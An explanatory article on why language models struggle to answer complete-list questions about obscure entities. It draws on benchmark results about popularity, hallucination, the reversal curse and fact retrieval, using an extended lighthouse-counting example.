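# Reliability of language models on exhaustive list questions about long-tail entities

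## What a question that asks for a complete list requires

A list question asks for every entity that satisfies a stated condition, such as all lighthouses in a county or all drugs under development for a rare disease. These entities form the answer set, whether or not anyone has listed them together. Answering a list question completely requires knowing each member of the set and knowing that there are no others, whereas a question about the capital of Bhutan requires only one fact.

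A language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, each time computing which fragment is likely to come next. It does this using billions of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training on very large collections of text. Facts that recur in that text are partly stored in the weights, and what a model can state from them without looking anything up is its parametric knowledge. A model can also answer from documents. In retrieval augmentation, software fetches documents and gives them to the model before it answers. A search agent is a model that issues its own searches, reads the results and decides when to stop. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) wrote 9,045 questions with three to ten correct answers each and tested 34 models on them, using a 100-point scale that penalises both missing and false entries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored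 34.6 from its weights alone and 84.7 when given the Wikipedia page behind each question. The second score is a best case because no search was needed to find the page.

### Famous and obscure members

In an invented county with 40 lighthouses, ten are famous and have long encyclopedia articles. The other thirty appear in a navigation list and perhaps on one enthusiast's web page. Those thirty are long-tail entities, part of the large majority of entities that people seldom write about. The name comes from a graph of entities ranked by how often texts mention them, in which the curve drops steeply from a few high values and then stays low and nearly flat for a long way. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the web-scale text that models train on as following a steep power law of this kind, with most knowledge appearing infrequently.

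Popularity is how much attention an entity gets, which researchers have to measure indirectly. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines seven indicators, including page views, links from other entities and the length of the entity's encyclopedia page. *Beyond Questions* (2026) uses only the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata, the free database that accompanies Wikipedia. In its random sample, 62% of entities had fewer than 20 statements, 33% had between 20 and 49, and the top 5% had 50 or more. The most direct measure is how often an entity appears in a model's training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted this across the 7.4 trillion tokens (word fragments) used to train OLMo, a family of openly released models. The counts were also long-tailed.

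Which entities count as long-tail depends on the measure and the threshold. *TailNLG* (2026) notes that no definition is widely accepted, and sets its own cutoff by the number of database claims. *LMEnt* (2025) groups Wikipedia entities by hyperlinks, which leaves 99.7% of them outside its top group. A cutoff at 50 Wikidata statements would leave about 95% outside. Under either cutoff, obscure entities vastly outnumber famous ones, so an answer set with thirty obscure members and ten famous ones is only mildly imbalanced by comparison.

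### Closed sets, open sets and doubtful members

Some sets have an official register that defines their members. By the 19th century star charts showed over a hundred constellations, because astronomers were free to invent new ones. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) agreed on a list of 88 in 1922 and approved their boundaries in 1928 (IAU, *The Constellations*). The set of IAU constellations has been closed since then, so anyone can check a list against the register, and a list with all 88 is complete by definition. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,183 questions on closed sets like this one. The members of these sets come from sources such as scientific classifications, textbooks and government documents, and topics on which authorities disagree are left out. A closed set can still have obscure members, such as the constellation Antlia, which most people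 who can name Orion could not name.

The Lighthouse Directory, which the retired professor Russ Rowlett has compiled since 1999, covers more than 24,800 lighthouses worldwide. Rowlett warns that it is incomplete because new information keeps arriving, so a lighthouse missing from the directory may still exist. Database researchers distinguish between a closed-world assumption, under which anything missing from a database is false, and an open-world assumption, under which it is unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) surveys the cases in between, where a database may be complete on some subjects but not on others.

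Counting the members of an open set requires a definition of a member. Rowlett counts a tower at least four metres tall, more substantial than a post or mast, that carries a light to guide mariners or was built to carry one. ARLHS, a society of amateur radio operators, keeps a rival world list with quite different rules. *What is a "light" or "lighthouse"?* requires that the light have appeared in an official chart or publication and that the structure be able to hold a radio operator with equipment. A light that vanished long ago keeps its number on the society's list as "historic", but a replica built for tourists never gets one. Rowlett lists lost lighthouses only if they disappeared after 2000. A tower in the invented county that burned down in 1950 would therefore be a correct entry under the society's rules and a false one under Rowlett's. There are also odd cases, such as the Statue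 of Liberty, which The World Lighthouse Hub records as a working lighthouse from 1886 to 1902.

Such differences change real totals. The State of Michigan (2023) counts more than 120 lighthouses in the state, and the official map *Michigan Lighthouses* numbers them up to 124. The Lighthouse Directory's *Lighthouses of the United States* covers more than 170 Michigan lights. Part of the gap probably comes from modern steel framework towers and from minor lights that the directory includes for interest. The counting method can also change a total greatly, even when the size threshold stays the same. In 1987, officials counted 6,852 Japanese islands with a coastline of at least 100 metres. A recount with the same threshold found 14,125, and *Japan’s Islands Double to 14,125 Following New Survey* attributes the rise mainly to better surveying. The earlier count had often treated a group of islets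 as one island and had left out thousands of islands, many of them in lakes and rivers (MPR News, 2023).

What belongs on a list can also change over time. In August 2026 the Directory's news page reported a contract to take apart the Chequamegon Point Lighthouse in Wisconsin, store the pieces and reassemble them later at a site not yet named. Whether it belongs on a list of Wisconsin's lighthouses will depend on when the question is asked. Test designers deal with this by writing the date into the condition. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran told their question writers to replace "What are the Flying Star Cafe locations?" with a question about locations that opened from 2000 to 2024. They point out that lists go stale faster than single answers, because every entry has to remain valid. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a set of 900 research tasks for search agents, ties its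 questions to dated or fixed sources such as the 2020 census.

Names cause both duplicates and omissions. One entity can have two names. "NE Patriots" and "New England Patriots" are the same team, and the Isle Royale light in Lake Superior is also called Menagerie Island. A system that treats two such names as separate entities lists the same one twice, which, as Gupta and colleagues observe, inflates the list and lowers its precision. Two entities can also share a name. Copper Harbor in Michigan has two rear range lights, one from 1865 and one from 1964 that stands in front of it. If a system merges them, the list omits one, and readers are unlikely to notice.

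### Precision, recall, F1 and exact success

Suppose the definition, the date and the names are settled and the county has exactly 40 lighthouses. A system lists 24 names, of which 18 are right. The other six are false entries, which are either real structures that fail the condition or lighthouses that do not exist. The 22 lighthouses missing from the list are omissions.

Precision is the share of listed entries that are correct, here 18/24, or 75%. Recall is the share of the answer set that the system listed, 18/40, or 45%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

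F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.45 / 1.20 ≈ 0.56

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A system that named only one lighthouse, correctly, would have 100% precision and 2.5% recall. The ordinary average of those is 51%, while F1 is about 5%. An evaluator can't tell from these figures which members are missing. If the 18 correct names include all ten famous lighthouses, the system found only eight of the thirty obscure ones, or 27%. In practice, evaluators compute recall against a reference list, which may also lack some members.

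Exact success is stricter than F1 because it requires a list to include every member and no false entries. Gupta and colleagues call such lists "fully correct" and report separate categories for lists that are partly right, wholly wrong, or complete but with false entries. A list that names 39 of 40 lighthouses and nothing false has an F1 of 0.99 but is not an exact success.

Exact success becomes less likely as the set grows, even if the system's chance of finding each member stays the same. If it finds each member with probability p, independently of the others, it finds all n members with probability pⁿ. For 40 lighthouses and p = 0.98, that is about 45%. The table gives the same calculation for sets of 10 (the longest answer in *ListQA*), 88 (the number of constellations) and 161 (the largest set in *KnowledgeBerg*).

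| Members in the set | p = 0.95 | p = 0.98 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 82% | 90% | 99% |
| 40 | 13% | 45% | 67% | 96% |
| 88 | 1% | 17% | 41% | 92% |
| 161 | 0.03% | 4% | 20% | 85% |

To have a 90% chance of finding all 40 lighthouses, a system would need to find each with probability 0.9974. These figures account only for omissions, but a single false entry would also make the list incorrect.

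Independence is a simplifying assumption. If one web page names all the county's lighthouses, a system that reads the page finds them all, but it may miss them all if it doesn't find the page. With p fixed at 0.98, the chance of finding all 40 could be as high as 98% if the failures always coincide, or as low as 20% if no two ever do, because 40 separate failures at 2% each take up 80% of the attempts. The value of p also varies between lighthouses. Suppose failures are independent again, but p is 0.99 for each of the ten famous lighthouses and 0.90 for each of the thirty obscure ones. Average recall is then 92%, but the system finds the whole set only about 4% of the time.

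F1 gives partial credit for each correct entry, so it can stay level as lists get longer even while the share of fully correct lists falls. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that list length had only a modest effect on scores for lists of three to ten entries, but this doesn't show that models complete longer lists as often as short ones.

### Checking an entry and establishing completeness

A reader who doubts one of the 24 names can check it without checking the other 23. A chart, a photograph or a government light list will usually show whether the lighthouse exists and is in the county. Longer lists take more work to check, but the work is finite and several people can share it.

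Calling a list of the county's lighthouses complete means claiming that none is missing. One counterexample refutes the claim, but no number of correct entries proves it. A further search that finds nothing new doesn't prove it either, since that search may have missed the same places as the one before. Gupta and colleagues describe the difficulty for a search agent as telling "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist." For a closed set, the register removes this difficulty. For an open set, the only options are to argue that the search covered every place where a member could be, or to estimate how many members remain. Readers can check the six false names because they are on the list, but nothing on the list shows that 22 lighthouses are missing.

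How much an omission matters depends on how the list is used. A tourist given only 39 of the lighthouses loses very little. In clinical diagnosis, the example Zhang and colleagues give, a doctor first lists the plausible conditions, and a missing one can lead to the wrong treatment. A well-documented case from medical research long predates language models. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, died after inhaling the drug hexamethonium. Anyone planning such a study has to find out which published reports describe harm from the substance, which is a list question. According to *Two deaths and two lessons*, the study protocol cited four reports covering 20 patients who had inhaled the drug without an adverse event. A reader could have looked up all four without learning of the danger.

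The US Office for Human Research Protections, in its letter to the university (OHRP (2001)), found that the investigators and the ethics board had failed to obtain published literature on a known association between hexamethonium and lung toxicity. It judged that routine database and internet searches, or recent textbooks, would have supplied this literature. A press account reproduced in Testing Treatments says the lead researcher searched a limited number of resources in good faith. These included PubMed, which then went back only to 1966, but articles from the 1950s had warned of lung damage. Both accounts agree that the warnings were in print, though they differ on how easy they were to find.

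The lead researcher's main evidence of safety, a 1978 study from the University of California, San Francisco, was also flawed. California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn’t Report Outcomes in Research Similar to Johns Hopkins* reports that the study's researchers left out two volunteers who fell ill, one of them seriously. A complete search might not have been enough to prevent the death.

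## How well an entity's popularity predicts errors about it

Experiments support a link between how rarely an entity appears in training text and how poorly a model retrieves facts about it. They do not support a fixed link between failed retrieval and false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, although a common argument that obscurity leads to false answers assumes one. A model that cannot retrieve an obscure lighthouse may put a false entry on its list, but it may also leave the lighthouse out or decline to answer.

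### How often training text mentions obscure entities

Many developers do not publish their training text, and counting an entity's mentions in it takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use a substitute for the count. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used monthly Wikipedia page views. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted mentions in five collections of text that developers had used for training. Their software tagged the entities in every document, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then ranked trivia questions by how many documents in each collection were relevant to the answer. The five rankings nearly matched, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others, so adding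 another collection adds few documents about it.

Page views measure how much people read about an entity, which can differ from how much they write about it, and models learn from the writing. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* compared Wikipedia popularity and counts in the training text with the popularity estimates that OLMo models gave when asked. The estimates agreed more closely with the training counts, particularly where the Wikipedia signal was weak or noisy. Page views are therefore probably least reliable for obscure entities. For example, a lighthouse whose encyclopedia page gets ten readers a month may appear in a dozen old gazetteers or in none.

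### From rare text to weak retrieval

Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The counts are rough because many of these documents don't answer the question. In a hand check of one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

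The researchers ran two tests of whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. In the first, people given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. In the second, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, once on a full collection and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing those documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that originally had many of them. Accuracy barely changed on questions that had few, because the model did poorly on those either way. The retraining test is much better evidence than the correlation alone that the number of relevant documents affects accuracy.

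Mallen and colleagues tested ten models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions they built from Wikidata statements. For almost every type of question, models were more accurate when the subject had more page views. The correlation was about 0.4 for the strongest model, a version of GPT-3 called davinci-003, and about 0.1 for a small one. A correlation of 0.4 is a clear trend over thousands of questions, but it is a poor predictor of whether a model will answer any one of them correctly. Accuracy also depended on the type of question. Models did well on which country a subject belongs to even when the subject was obscure, probably because a name often indicates the country.

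Increasing model size improved accuracy mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion weights scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and davinci-003 scored 19%. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM that competitive accuracy on rare facts would take about a quadrillion weights, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. Later results are less discouraging. *Beyond Questions* asked nine generations of OpenAI models to state everything they could about randomly chosen entities, most of them obscure. F1 rose from 0.135 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.443 for GPT-5.5, though not steadily. Factors other than size mattered too, since a Qwen model with 27 billion weights scored twice as high as Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

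The PopQA researchers also tested retrieval augmentation by fetching one Wikipedia paragraph for each question and giving it to the model. A model with 2.7 billion parameters and this help beat the unaided davinci-003 on the 4,000 least popular questions. On popular subjects, davinci-003 did as well or better from memory. Adding the paragraph changed davinci-003's answer from right to wrong on 10% of all questions. The paragraph contained the right answer for only 14% of those questions, compared with 42% overall. Fetching text only for subjects below a popularity threshold gave 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. The advantage on obscure subjects depends on finding the right page, and search engines can be weak on rare entities too.

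The gap between famous and obscure subjects persists in newer tests. *CommonWhy* (2026) used the same commonsense rules to build questions about well-known and long-tail entities, so both halves required the same reasoning. Every model tested did worse on the long-tail half.

### Errors caused by shared names

Some of the measured gap between popular and obscure entities comes from ambiguous questions. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) gives the example of "Abe Lincoln", the name of both a president and a musician in Wikidata. If a test asks for Abe Lincoln's occupation and expects the musician's, a model that answers "politician" is marked wrong even though it answered a reasonable reading of the question. Models and readers both tend to assume that a name on its own refers to the most famous entity with that name, so this kind of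 marking error mostly affects obscure entities and makes them look harder than they are.

*LongTailQA* (Xion, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) found that 8 to 30% of the long-tail questions in three widely used test sets, including PopQA, are about an entity that shares its name with another. Rewriting the questions to identify the entity raised accuracy by up to 24.7%. Although this is the largest gain and not a typical one, it is big enough to cast doubt on exact figures for long-tail entities. Models that used retrieval gained considerably more than models answering from memory, probably because a search for an ambiguous name mostly returns pages about the most famous entity with that name.

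Clearer questions do not remove every mix-up. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) added identifying details, such as a book's year of publication, where names were ambiguous. Asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 still named Chuck Palahniuk instead of Stuart Woods, although the year ruled out Palahniuk's better-known novel of the same title. When grading a list, a person who compares only names can make the opposite mistake and give credit for an obscure lighthouse when the model's answer referred to a famous one elsewhere.

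### What models do when they cannot retrieve a fact

*Head-to-Tail* allowed models to answer "unsure", so it can separate missing knowledge from false answers. Sun and colleagues ranked entities by popularity and split the ranking into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The groups differed greatly in size. For films, ranked by votes on the website IMDb, the head contained 767 titles and the tail contained 99.94% of all titles. The researchers then wrote 18,171 questions, divided equally among the groups. The table gives their results as percentages of questions. The last column, calculated from the others, gives wrong answers as a share of the questions the model answered.

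| Model | Entities | Right | Wrong | Unsure or no answer | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40.3 | 23.3 | 36.4 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | Middle | 33.4 | 19.7 | 46.9 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | Tail | 19.0 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B | Head | 16.2 | 30.3 | 53.5 | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | Middle | 13.2 | 33.0 | 53.8 | 71% |
| Llama 2 70B | Tail | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 | 86% |

Both models gave fewer right answers about less popular entities. GPT-4 also gave fewer wrong answers, because it declined far more often. Llama 2 declined at nearly the same rate regardless of popularity, so its wrong answers increased as its right ones fell. The answers each model did give were still less reliable for obscure entities, so a reader has reason to trust them less.

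Two models can have equal knowledge and very different error rates. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59% because Gemma declined less often. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. *KGHaluBench* notes that declining avoids errors but limits a model's usefulness.

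Things that do not exist are an extreme case of obscurity, because no training text describes them. Models still do not always make something up about them, so a failure to retrieve does not always lead to a falsehood. *PhantomBench* (2026) found hallucination rates on non-existent concepts from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what a concept means and in 16.2% when asked whether it exists. *Beyond Questions* requested facts about 100 invented entities, such as the Valdora Strait, and told models to return an empty list when they did not know. GPT-5.4 supplied facts for 22 of the entities, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

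Training affects how confidently a model errs. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It counted wrong answers to which a model assigned an average probability of at least 0.95 per word fragment. Across about 22,000 questions, the raw models gave 38 to 104 such answers and the post-trained models gave 560 to 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. On PopQA, these errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 page views a month. The same gaps in training text thus led to confident errors much more often after post-training. All five models were small, with at most 14 billion weights. Post-training may also make models more cautious, as Sun and colleagues suspected it was the reason GPT-4 so often declined to answer.

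How a model fails may have little to do with the subject's popularity. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) studied facts that a Llama 2 model had stored but retrieved only under some wordings of the question. They sorted about 200 failures by hand. Just over half named a wrong entity, and the rest were vague or irrelevant. These proportions were similar for subjects with fewer than 10,000 page views a year and those with more than a million.

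Models can make more errors by association when a subject is popular. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city that texts often mention alongside Obama. To find such errors, they blocked the subject's name from influencing the answer and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They counted an error as one of association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. For Llama 3 8B, these errors rose from 1% of answers on the least popular subjects to 14% on the most popular, while other errors fell from 94% to 34% but remained the majority of errors. The models had to complete a sentence and had no set way to decline, so the 94% may not hold for a model that can answer "unsure".

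### Popularity and open-ended answers

In June 2026, *Beyond Questions* asked three models for everything they knew about 200 entities from each of three popularity bands. This is closer to a list question than a test with one answer per question, because the model decides how long its answer is. Here precision is the share of a model's statements that reference documents supported, and recall is the share of facts from those documents that the model stated.

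| Model | Measure | Under 20 Wikidata statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.542 |

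GPT-5.4 left out more about obscure entities than about famous ones, but what it stated was nearly as accurate. DeepSeek V3.2 had lower recall and precision for entities outside the most popular band. Llama 4 Scout stated so little about any entity that popularity made almost no difference.

The instructions may account for part of the drop in recall. They told models to expect 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and perhaps only 5 or 10 for less popular ones, so a model that followed them would list fewer facts about an obscure entity even if it could list more. Settings can also change how much a model lists without any change in its training. When *Beyond Questions* ran Claude Opus 4.6 at low reasoning effort, the model returned nothing for 90 of 500 entities. At high effort it returned nothing for only 15, so it evidently had knowledge of some of the entities it had left blank.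 Its recall also rose from 17% to 31%, while its precision fell from 85% to 77%.

### The popularity of the subject, the answer and the pair

Most of these tests measure the popularity of a question's subject. If a question asks which county a lighthouse is in, the lighthouse is the subject and the county is the answer. If it asks for a list of the lighthouses in a county, the county is the subject and the lighthouses are the answers. The county's popularity is the same for every lighthouse, so it cannot explain why one appears on the list and another does not. The lighthouses can differ in their own popularity and in how many texts mention them together with the county.

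The number of texts that mention both an entity and the answer often predicts errors better than the number that mention the entity. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer correlated with the number of documents that mentioned the subject alone or the answer alone. A county's fame therefore does little to help a model list an obscure lighthouse that few texts place there. A well-known lighthouse can also be hard to retrieve if most texts about it don't mention the county.

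In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They compared three predictors of accuracy: the popularity of the entity in the question, the popularity of the answer (both measured by the number of Wikipedia language editions), and the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. With the other two held constant, the number of shared articles was usually the best predictor for films and songs, with correlations of up to 0.39. The director's popularity had almost no effect. For birthplaces, the city's popularity was the best predictor for two of the three models tested, possibly because few articles mention both a player and their birthplace, and a model that guesses a large city will sometimes be right.

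The subject's popularity also matters. Ni and colleagues found that, among answers with similar pair counts, models did better when the count was high relative to the subject's popularity. This makes long lists harder, because people write about many things in a county with 40 lighthouses, several towns and a long history, and each obscure lighthouse is a tiny part of that writing.

Popularity may also affect which false entries appear. In *Popular but Wrong*, roughly 40 to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones, and the other five models ranged from 44 to 79%. If a model drew its wrong answers at random from the correct answers to other questions, about half would be more popular than the correct ones. The results for films and songs are mostly close to that baseline, and the median director that GPT-3.5 wrongly named had articles in only 5 language editions,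 against 21 for the right one. The results for birthplaces are well above the baseline, at 69 to 79% for the other five models, and GPT-3.5's median wrong city had articles in 186 editions, against 75 for the right one. The bias towards famous names thus seems strongest on the facts models have learned least well, although the study shows only a correlation.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) also found that models answering multiple-choice questions tend to pick well-known wrong options over less-known right ones. In one case the model chose Marguerite of Valois when the answer was Marie de' Medici. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers and estimated that at least 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025. These disproportionately credited already prominent scholars. Because models help write reference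 lists, this is perhaps the closest evidence on false entries in answers to list questions. It suggests that a false entry in the county's list of lighthouses may well be a famous one from the next county.

### The effect on a list of lighthouses

Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of listing each of ten famous lighthouses and a 0.3 chance of listing each of thirty obscure ones. On average, it will list nine of the famous lighthouses and nine of the obscure ones, so it will miss one famous lighthouse and twenty-one obscure ones.

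| Lighthouses | In the county | Chance of listing each | Expected on the list | Expected omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| Obscure | 30 | 0.3 | 9 | 21 |
| All | 40 | | 18 | 22 |

Recall is 45%, as in the earlier example. Half of the correct entries are famous, although only a quarter of the county's lighthouses are. Someone who knows only the ten famous lighthouses would find nine of them on the list and might conclude that it was about 90% complete. On average, 21 of the 22 omissions are lighthouses this reader doesn't know.

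The two probabilities do not determine how many false entries the list has. A model that lists only what it retrieves would name 18 lighthouses with a precision of 100%. One that also made a wrong guess for each missing lighthouse would list 40 names with a precision of 45%. Both would have the same recall. Unless the user asks for exactly 40 names, the model can stop instead of guessing. The theoretical lower bound on errors that comes from singletons, facts that occur exactly once in training text, also allows a model to decline to answer.

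Most of the room for improvement is in the obscure lighthouses. Listing every famous one without fail would add one correct entry on average, while raising the model's chance of listing each obscure one from 0.3 to 0.6 would add nine.

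## How a model produces a list from memory

After each entry in a list, a language model computes probabilities for what comes next, which may be another entry or a marker that ends the answer. To be correct, each new entry must belong to the answer set and not repeat an earlier one. A list of a region's lighthouses, for example, may omit one because the model never learned where it stands, failed to retrieve that fact, or ended the list before reaching it.

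### Raising every answer and suppressing the used ones

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) examined two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, as they listed three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. For both models and all three kinds of list, the results fitted a process in which the model raises the scores of all the answers at each step and then lowers the scores of those already written. The alternative was that the model steers away from used answers beforehand and retrieves a different one each time.

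Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier words to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, and researchers think it holds many of the model's stored facts. Suppose a model is listing three cities in China and has already written "Beijing". In the middle layers, attention copies information about China to the last position. The feed-forward parts then raise the scores of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, although Beijing is already on the list. From about layer 28, attention to the word "Beijing" lowers that city's score and the feed-forward parts lower it further, which leaves Shanghai with the highest score.

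Yan and Jia used several methods to establish this. Early decoding converts the output of one part of one layer into word scores, as if it were the model's final output. It shows where a score rises or falls, but not whether the model depends on that part. Causal tracing tests this dependence. Yan and Jia added noise to the subject (the country, artist or actor) or to the earlier answers, then restored the normal activity of selected parts and measured how much the next answer's probability recovered. Restoring the most important places raised that probability by about 0.55 or more in both cases.

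In a third test, called a knockout, they blocked attention from the last position to the earlier answers. The feed-forward layers then suppressed those answers less, but also supported new answers less. Earlier entries therefore help a model both avoid repeats and retrieve later entries.

Yan and Jia studied only three-entry lists in which every entry was correct. These were about 70% of the country lists but only 10 to 15% of the song and film lists, partly because their matching of titles was strict. They also tracked only the three answers that the model eventually wrote. The results explain how a model avoids naming Beijing twice, but they don't show whether it also raises the score of an obscure city that it never names. They also don't show whether suppression still works on the 40th entry, when the model has 39 earlier answers to suppress.

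Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, asked five open models to name as many animals as they could. The models named them in clusters, such as several sea animals followed by several pets. The researchers decoded the 25 most active concepts in the intermediate layers and counted how many were animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. As this count fell, the model became more likely to switch categories. In three of the four models they could analyse this way, this count predicted switches better than the total number of unnamed animals left in the category.

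A model thus tends to leave a category when it runs out of members it can easily recall, even if others remain. If it listed lighthouses shore by shore, it might name the famous ones on the north shore and move on. This example extrapolates from animal names, which are common words, unlike most lighthouse names.

### Facts learned in the other direction

Text about a lighthouse usually gives its name first and then its location. A list question gives the county and asks for the names, so the model has to retrieve the fact in the opposite direction.

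A model can fail to recall a name from a description even after training on a sentence that links the two. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Given the description, the model supplied the correct name 96.7% of the time when the training sentences had put the description first, but never when they had put the name first. In the second case, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Models could make the same connection when the fact was in the prompt, so the failure was specific to facts learned in training.

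The same researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. Given those parents' names, it identified the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence about word order, because nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the training text and GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each starting with the person's name. The models then had to name a person from details such as birth date, university and employer. Accuracy was close to zero even when the question gave all six details. Rewording and shuffling the biographies did not help, and neither did training larger models on up to five million people. Accuracy improved only when the training text put some details before the name.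 Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that language models cannot serve as databases.

When tested on *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could give the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time. It could work backwards through Bible verses, though, by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number. This works because verse numbers appear both before and after the text of a verse.

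Later work supports word order as the cause but suggests the failure is less absolute. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models handled inverse relations, and training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry found that training models to fill in hidden words let them answer many reversed questions, but accuracy on those questions fell to 0% when training never hid the first entity in a fact. Even the successful models appeared to store the two directions as separate entries.

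However, a model may not need to see reversed facts in training to answer reversed questions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training text of a model with a billion weights. Its success on reversed questions rose from near zero to as much as 50%.

Word order probably affects obscure entities most. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) reports that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because word and fact frequencies are so uneven. A famous lighthouse appears in so many sentences that some will mention its county first, but an obscure one may appear in a single sentence that starts with its name. A web page headed "Lighthouses of the county", with the names underneath, puts the county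 first, as a list question does. One such page in the training text could therefore help more than several articles about individual lighthouses, although the reversal experiments did not test questions with dozens of correct answers.

### Stored facts that a model fails to retrieve

If a model leaves a lighthouse off a list, the omission alone does not show whether the model ever learned about it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) devised separate tests for storage and retrieval. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, for example, that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

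To test whether a model had stored a fact, researchers gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears. The model had to continue the text or answer a direct question about the fact. If more than half of its gradable answers on either task were correct, the researchers counted the fact as encoded, meaning stored in the weights.

To test retrieval, the researchers removed the article and asked four questions. They asked where Oasis played its first gig in two different wordings, and then asked twice which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A model had to answer each question correctly more than half the time. The researchers ran the test with and without thinking, meaning intermediate text the model writes before its answer. With eight responses per question, the 13 models produced more than 4 million graded answers.

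The table gives results for four of the models as percentages of all facts. The last column is the sum of the other three.

| Model | Stored, retrieved directly | Stored, retrieved only with thinking | Stored, not retrieved | All stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 98.0 |

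GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to retrieve 26 to 34% of them when they answered without thinking first. Larger models differed from smaller ones mainly in storing more facts. The share of facts that were neither stored nor answered fell from 85% in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion, and retrieval failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

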